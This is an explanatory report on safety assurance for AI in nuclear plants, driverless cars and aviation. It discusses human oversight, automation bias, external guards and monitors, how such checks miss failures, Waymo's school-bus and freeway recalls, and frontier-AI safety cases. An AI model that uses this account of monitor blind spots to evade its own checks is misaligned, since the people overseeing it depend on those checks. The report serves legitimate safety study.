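When AI only advises, a person can in principle check each answer before acting on it. American nuclear plants now use language models this way. Atomic Canyon installed one at Diablo Canyon in California in 2024. In August 2026 it launched NIVA, an assistant that answers questions from regulatory and industry documents and finds records of similar past events, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026). An October *IEEE Spectrum* article, quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), reported that most of the 94 US reactors had adopted AI, and that NIVA and the assistants of a competitor, Nuclearn, were not used to operate the plants.

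Suppose an engineer asks such an assistant about past cases of vibration in a coolant pump. It returns three cases, all due to worn bearings, with links to the records. The engineer can open the links and check that the summaries are accurate. But if the assistant left out a fourth case, in which the shaft had cracked, the engineer couldn't tell from the answer that it was missing. To find it, the engineer would have to search the records another way. Adelard considers omissions and bias much harder to identify than incorrect statements. It also warns that plants may adopt AI to get through more work or to employ less skilled staff, which would leave less time or knowledge for checking.

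Good writing can make a wrong answer more convincing. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study in which better-quality explanations from a language model raised by 71 per cent the odds that readers of medical scans accepted a wrong suggestion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer AI errors when a correction took extra work. A link to the exact passage in a record is therefore more useful than a persuasive summary.

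Atomic Canyon was also developing a troubleshooting assistant in August, with a pilot planned for later in the year. Adelard thinks such advice needs more care than factual information, because people can usually check a fact elsewhere but may be unable to work out the reasons for a recommendation. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC know of no standards specific to AI that supports decisions in a reactor control room. They would expect the operator to apply the closest existing standards, identify the gaps and manage the remaining risk in other ways.

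### Taking over from an autonomous machine

The supervisor of an autonomous robot can't check each movement in advance. ONR and the Environment Agency report that the sandbox participants wanted people to step in only when the AI enters an undefined fault condition and the robot is already in a safe state. They would then decide whether to reassess the task, recover the robot or call for maintenance.

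This order of events makes the person's job much easier. Swain and Guttmann's 1983 handbook for the US nuclear regulator estimates that a control-room crew will fail to diagnose an abnormal event 1 time in 10 within ten minutes of a clear signal, 1 in 100 within twenty and 1 in 1,000 within thirty. These figures describe trained crews in conventional plants, so nobody should apply them to AI unchanged, but they show how much extra time helps.

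The arrangement helps only if something detects the fault. If the glovebox robot's network misjudges a movement and no monitor reacts, the robot continues and the supervisor again has to watch for faults.

The supervisor also needs to know the machine's state. An arm holding an open container may have stopped because its camera failed. If the supervisor assumes it was a false alarm and restarts the arm, it will move without a working camera. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC want designers to plan how control passes to the person and when it can return to the AI. For the glovebox, the operator could require that, before any restart, someone confirms the arm's position, what it is holding and why it stopped.

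Someone who seldom does a job also gets worse at it. If the robot completes 9,990 of 10,000 movements a year, its supervisor makes only ten, and they are likely to be the hardest. ONR and the Environment Agency list loss of the skill base among the unintended consequences that a hazard analysis should cover. Adelard expects supervisors to be able to do the task themselves, by hand or with conventional tools, so the operator has to schedule practice that production no longer requires.

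### What a safety case can credit

Nuclear safety cases already count people's actions as safeguards. In human reliability analysis, an analyst divides a task into steps, works out how a person could get each one wrong, and estimates the chance of each error from data and expert judgement. The analyst then adjusts the estimates for conditions such as time pressure, training and the clarity of the instruments.

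This analysis works well for a crane driver who has to stop the grab when a depth alarm sounds. The analyst knows what the alarm means, what the driver should do and how long it takes. According to Adelard, such analysis relies heavily on an accurate description of the system's behaviour and clear criteria for success and failure. If a neural network drives the crane, the analyst would need to know what the supervisor will see just before the crane digs a crater. There may be nothing unusual to see, and without a list of warning signs the analyst has no sound basis for estimating how often a person will notice them.

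The operator can simplify the supervisor's task enough to analyse it, for instance by having the supervisor press stop whenever the grab passes a painted mark. But a depth limiter can usually do a task that clear, and it doesn't depend on anyone's attention. Supervisors are most useful when the warning signs are hard to define, but that is also when an analyst can justify the least credit for them. A cautious safety case would claim no credit for general watchfulness unless the operator had measured it.

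Adelard also warns that organisations often include a person as a "liability sink", someone who takes the blame for problems they had little chance of noticing or fixing. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, while the test driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver was at fault, but blaming the driver did not protect other pedestrians. An assessor can check for this in a safety case by asking whether the named supervisor has the information, time and authority to intervene.

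### What helps people catch errors

There is limited evidence that training alone solves the problem. The doctors in the 2025 trial had each completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, and bad advice still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat. Warnings may not be enough either. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites research in which clinicians followed incorrect advice on chest X-rays even after being told that the system was unreliable. Skill in the task itself seems to protect people better, which is another reason to preserve it. The most experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the least experienced.

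The evidence for better displays is more encouraging. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained doctors six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half the doctors also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9. Part of the gain probably came from the ratings themselves rather than from how they were displayed. If the three models made the same mistake as ChatGPT, the light could be green even though the advice was wrong.

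*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which requiring people to decide before they see the AI's answer also reduced over-reliance. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 1,592 members of the public made an identification before seeing advice, and they switched to a wrong answer in only 9 per cent of trials. Both they and a group of military cadets rejected correct advice more often than they switched to a wrong answer. A weld inspector could record a verdict before seeing the network's. The inspector would then search every weld properly, but the plant would save no inspection time.

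Two human checkers can fail together, just as two networks can. Suppose each of two inspectors misses 1 crack in 10. For two people whose work is closely linked, Swain and Guttmann's handbook puts the second person's chance of failing, once the first has failed, at

(1 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.55

Both would then miss about 1 crack in 18, instead of 1 in 100. To bring the inspections closer to independence, the operator can hide the first inspector's verdict and the network's from the second inspector.

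Whether users challenge the AI depends on culture as well as procedure. The sandbox participants wanted users to begin in "a spirit of distrust" and to challenge the AI where appropriate. They also noted that an operator may eventually have to justify overruling it. If operators have to give reasons only when they overrule the AI, agreeing with it becomes easier, so a plant could ask for reasons on a sample of decisions of both kinds.

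The operator can test supervisors by secretly inserting known errors, as airport security does with fake images of weapons. As in the earlier tests, catching all 29 of 29 inserted errors would support a miss rate of at most 1 in 10. But frequent tests keep people more alert than real failures would, and the operator can insert only the kinds of error that somebody has thought of.

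## What if no simpler system can catch the failure?

The glovebox wall, the pond robot's whiskers and the silo's depth limiter all deal with dangers that simple equipment can block or measure, and the machines they protect against can stop without causing harm. Some jobs meet neither condition. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC accept that conventional technology may not be able to prevent the consequences of a failure in some uses of AI. They also expect that in certain applications those consequences may be so severe that an operator would find it very hard to justify using AI.

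### Where containment runs out

Containment often needs a safe state that the machine can reach in time. A robot arm can cut its own power, but an aircraft fifty metres above a runway has to land or climb away, and it needs reliable guidance for either.

A checker may also need the same perception as the component it checks. A program checking a weld network's answer of "no crack" would have to look for cracks itself, whereas the trolley's laser can measure the distance to a drum without recognising it as a drum.

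Some errors look like correct answers. If an AI component reports the strength of a concrete wall as 40 megapascals when it is actually 25, a range check will accept the figure, because both are ordinary strengths for concrete. Engineers would discover the mistake only if they tested the concrete or the wall began to fail.

If many sites use the same model, they can all fail together. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC warn of this for AI systems that several reactors share. Suppose 20 reactors use AI tools to set maintenance intervals for their pumps, and each tool has a 1 in 100 chance of a serious mistake. If the tools are unrelated, there is practically no chance that every reactor gets bad intervals, but if the reactors all share one tool, the chance is 1 in 100. The average number of affected reactors is the same in both cases. However, a site's safety case may assume that it can borrow spare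 pumps and specialist staff from other sites, and a shared mistake could make that assumption false when the site needs help.

### A pedestrian the car does not see

Driving combines most of these difficulties. In a simplified driverless car, neural networks turn the sensor readings into a list of nearby objects, and a conventional program checks that the car can stop before it reaches any of them. The distance it needs is

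speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × braking rate)

At 14 metres a second (about 50 kilometres an hour), with half a second to react and braking at 6 metres per second squared, the car needs about 23 metres to stop. Engineers can verify such a program thoroughly. But if the networks miss a pedestrian 15 metres ahead, the pedestrian is not on the list, so the program finds no problem and lets the car drive on.

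The program could instead take raw readings from a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, and brake for anything in the car's path. This would catch many of the pedestrians that the networks missed. However, a lidar also picks up steam, spray and drifting plastic bags. To ignore those safely, the program would have to tell them apart from people, and the car needed a neural network to do that.

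The car can't safely brake for steam as well, because braking on a motorway can cause a crash. A driver following 30 metres behind at 30 metres a second, who takes 1.5 seconds to react, will travel 45 metres before starting to brake. If the driverless car brakes hard from the same speed, that driver will hit it even if their brakes are just as good.

Even after a driverless car has stopped, it may fail to choose a safe next action. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over to the side of the road, a sensible response to many collisions, and dragged her about six metres. Choosing the right safe state required detecting that she was underneath the car.

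### How developers argue instead

Developers of driverless cars therefore try to show that the whole perception system rarely misses anything important and that the car drives at least as safely as a careful person. Many combine cameras, lidar and radar, which work in physically different ways. At night, a camera may barely register a pedestrian in dark clothes, while the lidar's laser pulse still bounces back. The sensors' failures are only partly independent, because heavy rain can degrade both cameras and lidar, and a single network may interpret all the readings.

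Two documents give developers a structure for the argument. The American standards body UL first published UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, in 2020. It requires a safety case and an independent assessment, and lists topics the case must address. The developer chooses the technology and has to justify the level of risk it considers acceptable. UL 4600 also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements that test the claims in the safety case during service. For example, a developer that claims its car leaves cyclists at least 1.5 metres of room has to count how often the car comes closer. Too many close passes show the claim is false, even if the car never touches a cyclist.

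ISO/PAS 8800, published by the International Organization for Standardization in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It supplements two older standards, one for faults in electronics and one for systems that work as designed but are not good enough, such as a camera that low sun can dazzle. Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers derive the AI component's safety requirements from the vehicle's, manage the training data to suit those requirements, look for the causes of errors and keep collecting evidence after release. Neither ISO/PAS 8800 nor UL 4600 sets a failure rate that every component must meet, so the developer and the assessor have to argue about whether the evidence is enough.

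Waymo described its approach in 2023. It mainly claims that its cars pose no unreasonable risk, and it divides the hazards into three layers: vehicle architecture, behaviour in traffic, and operations in service. Reviewers judge each new software release on evidence from simulation, closed tracks and public roads. One benchmark is a computer model of a driver who is always sober and watching the road. Waymo reported in 2022 that, in simulations of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, this model avoided 62.5 per cent of the collisions and Waymo's software avoided 75 per cent.

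The benchmark is useful because it sets a higher standard than the average driver. But the simulations were based on human drivers' crashes, so they leave out mistakes that only a neural network would make. Waymo's injury record on real roads is good and covers those mistakes too, but it may not reveal a specific, repeated error that has not yet hurt anyone.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations by Waymo cars, and that schools in Atlanta recorded six more. In one Austin incident, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

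Waymo said it had updated the software on all affected cars by 17 November 2025. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that when Waymo announced a recall on 5 December, it said it believed the update was enough and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts. The update had then been in full use for less than three weeks, which is a short time to rule out a rare error.

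Another car passed a bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. The car stopped for the bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

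A simple rule could have helped, even though no simple program could have recognized the school bus and its signals. The car had already stopped, and a car can usually stay stopped on a city street for a few minutes safely. One assistant's wrong answer was enough to set it moving again. Waymo could require two assistants to agree before a car passes a possible school bus, which would add some delay. The two would have to answer separately, and both might misread the same poor image.

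The other vehicles complicate the comparison with people. In a statement quoted in Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026), Waymo's chief safety officer pointed out that none of the incidents had involved a collision and was confident that the cars were safer than human drivers around school buses. Even if they are, that doesn't show that the correction worked. In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, opened a review of 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the violations it knew of had happened after the update. It hasn't decided whether the remedy was adequate. The NTSB hasn't finished its investigation either. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

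Waymo corrected a second problem by taking its cars off freeways. Rivers (2026) counts eleven incidents involving closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November 2026 in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, none with a collision or injury. A checker that looked only for obstacles might have made this error more likely, because an empty closed lane looks safer than the busy one beside it. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that California's motor vehicle department restricted Waymo's permit on 11 November after finding "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway trips in every market.

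On 30 November Waymo issued a recall that apparently covered its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles, and the remedy was to keep them off freeways. A second recall the same day concerned cars that failed to stay stopped when police officers signalled to them by hand, for which Waymo had no remedy yet. Both recalls show that one weakness can affect a whole fleet at once, although an operator can also withdraw a function from all of it just as quickly.

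### What aviation accepts in place of a failure probability

Aviation regulators limit the probability of failure for aircraft systems, but they do not normally ask for a failure probability for the software. Instead, they ask for stricter development of software whose failure would be more serious. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, has 71 objectives for the most critical programs and 26 for programs whose failure would have only minor effects. Developers meet many of these objectives by tracing code to requirements, which they cannot do for a trained network.

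EASA's alternative is learning assurance, a planned set of activities for finding and correcting errors in the way a model learns. Under its 2024 guidance, a developer works through these steps:

1. Define the operating domain and the component's requirements.
2. Show that the data covers the domain and reflects real use, and keep separate data for the final tests.
3. Train the model and document the choices made along the way.
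4. Test the trained model's performance and its stability under small changes to the inputs.
5. Convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer and test it again.

A network that finds runways in camera images might have to work across five distance bands, three kinds of light, four kinds of weather and ten runway types. The developer then has 600 combinations to cover, and at 30 images each, the data set needs 18,000. An assessor can check this coverage, but somebody has to think of the right categories first. If nobody lists wet runways, the data can cover all 600 combinations and still contain no reflections.

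A developer therefore offers measured performance, together with reasons to expect similar performance in service. There are mathematical guarantees that a network will do as well on new data, but for large networks they are usually too loose to be useful. EASA asks for further risk mitigation, such as a monitor or a backup, where the developer cannot explain or assure the model well enough. EASA also limits its 2024 guidance to AI that assists people or works in a team with them, which leaves out the hardest case, where the AI acts alone and nobody can take over.

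The rules are still at the proposal stage. EASA drafted its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, in response to the European Union's AI Act, and opened a consultation in November 2025. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. In a September 2026 paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) still listed NPA 2025-07 alongside a proposed third issue of its guidance.

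The industry standard has also been slow to arrive. In 2019, EUROCAE and SAE International, which write many of aviation's technical standards, set up a joint group to produce a process for developing and certifying machine-learning components. By the end of 2025, the group had still not published the standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Its first edition is meant for models that stop learning before they enter service. Without a recognised standard, a developer has to agree with the regulator on what evidence will be enough for each project.

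### How much trust does the AI need?

In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) object to the effort to make AI trustworthy. They argue that tests are not enough for a critical system, because engineers must also know how it works, how it fails and why it has the properties that safety depends on. Since nobody knows this about a neural network, they would treat the network as an untrusted black box and have something outside it check its output during operation. The purpose of the system determines how dependable each part has to be, and several layers of defence keep any single failure from causing an accident.

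They concede that a guard for perception may itself need AI. Someone could argue from this that certain functions require trust in the AI. If only a second network can catch a missed pedestrian, the safety case depends on that network, and the developer needs evidence about its data, training and tests instead of the first's.

Bloomfield and Rushby's best reply is that the guard's task can be easier than the main network's. The main network must identify each object and predict where it will go next, while the guard only has to detect a person-sized object close ahead. The guard can also err on the side of caution. Bloomfield and Rushby call for AI checkers that differ from the systems they monitor and are demonstrably more reliable.

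In the following example, which uses made-up figures, the guard makes the car safer but barely reduces the amount of road testing. Suppose someone steps in front of a car once every 10,000 miles, and the developer wants the car to miss no more than 1 in 1,000 of these people. If the main network misses 1 in 100, the guard has to catch at least nine-tenths of the people it misses. To support that claim at 95 per cent confidence, the guard would have to catch 29 such people without missing any, and the fleet would have to drive about 29 million miles to encounter them. Testing the two networks together against the target of 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 encounters, or 30 million miles.

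A conventional guard changes this, because engineers can also use their knowledge of its design as evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby's approach is therefore most convincing where a simple guard exists, even one that covers only part of the danger. For example, a lidar rule that applies only below 30 kilometres an hour, where needless braking does less harm, could protect pedestrians in car parks without relying on a neural network.

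When no simpler system can catch an AI component's failures, one argument for trusting it anyway is that society already trusts human drivers after a short test and on the strength of their record, though nobody can inspect their brains. This comparison supports judging a component by its performance, but it is a weaker reason to trust a whole fleet, because vehicles that share a network, unlike human drivers, can all make the same mistake at once. Learning assurance can make such mistakes less likely, but careful training is not evidence of a particular failure rate. A developer who has to trust the network should therefore limit the vehicles' speed, number and operating areas to what the tests and operating record support.

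Consequences are hardest to bound for general-purpose models, such as large language models, because nobody fixes their use in advance. An engineer can calculate the hardest blow a robot arm can deliver, but a model that writes software, answers medical questions and operates a computer has no single worst outcome to design for. Bloomfield and Rushby add that correct answers are hard to specify for many such tasks, and that a model can do harm by working well, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl, Sett and colleagues sketch a safety case based on inability, in which tests show that the model lacks the capabilities to cause a catastrophe even if it tried. Their illustrative limit is a 1 in 10 million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Like a weak motor in a robot, a lack of capability limits harm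 without relying on good behaviour. But the argument fails once a model becomes capable enough, and Buhl and colleagues acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to assure the safety of such systems reliably.

### Deciding not to use AI

An operator who can neither contain an AI component's failures nor justify enough trust in it can decide not to use AI. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC note that AI may complicate an otherwise straightforward system, and that a machine can be autonomous without AI. Lille's metro, for example, has run driverless trains since 1983. The trains follow a fixed track, platform doors keep people off it, and conventional signalling keeps the trains apart, so the trains don't have to recognise pedestrians.

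Changing the surroundings can also take one decision away from the AI. A school bus could send out a radio signal whenever its stop arm was out, and a few lines of ordinary code could keep a driverless car stopped until the signal ended. A perception error would then matter only if the transmitter was missing or broken. Somebody would have to fit and maintain the transmitters, and cars would still need to recognise buses without them.

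The decision can apply to only part of a job, and it can change later. Waymo still drives on city streets, and the three regulators expect that better methods may eventually show that people can rely on AI where failure would have significant consequences. Until then, an operator can use AI for the parts of a job where failure is tolerable and leave the rest to people or conventional equipment.

Doing without AI has risks too. Crashes involving human drivers, for example, kill about 40,000 people a year in the United States. Deciding against AI is also easier while the old method is still in place. A plant that has dismissed its weld inspectors cannot switch off the neural network that replaced them and return to human inspection the next day.
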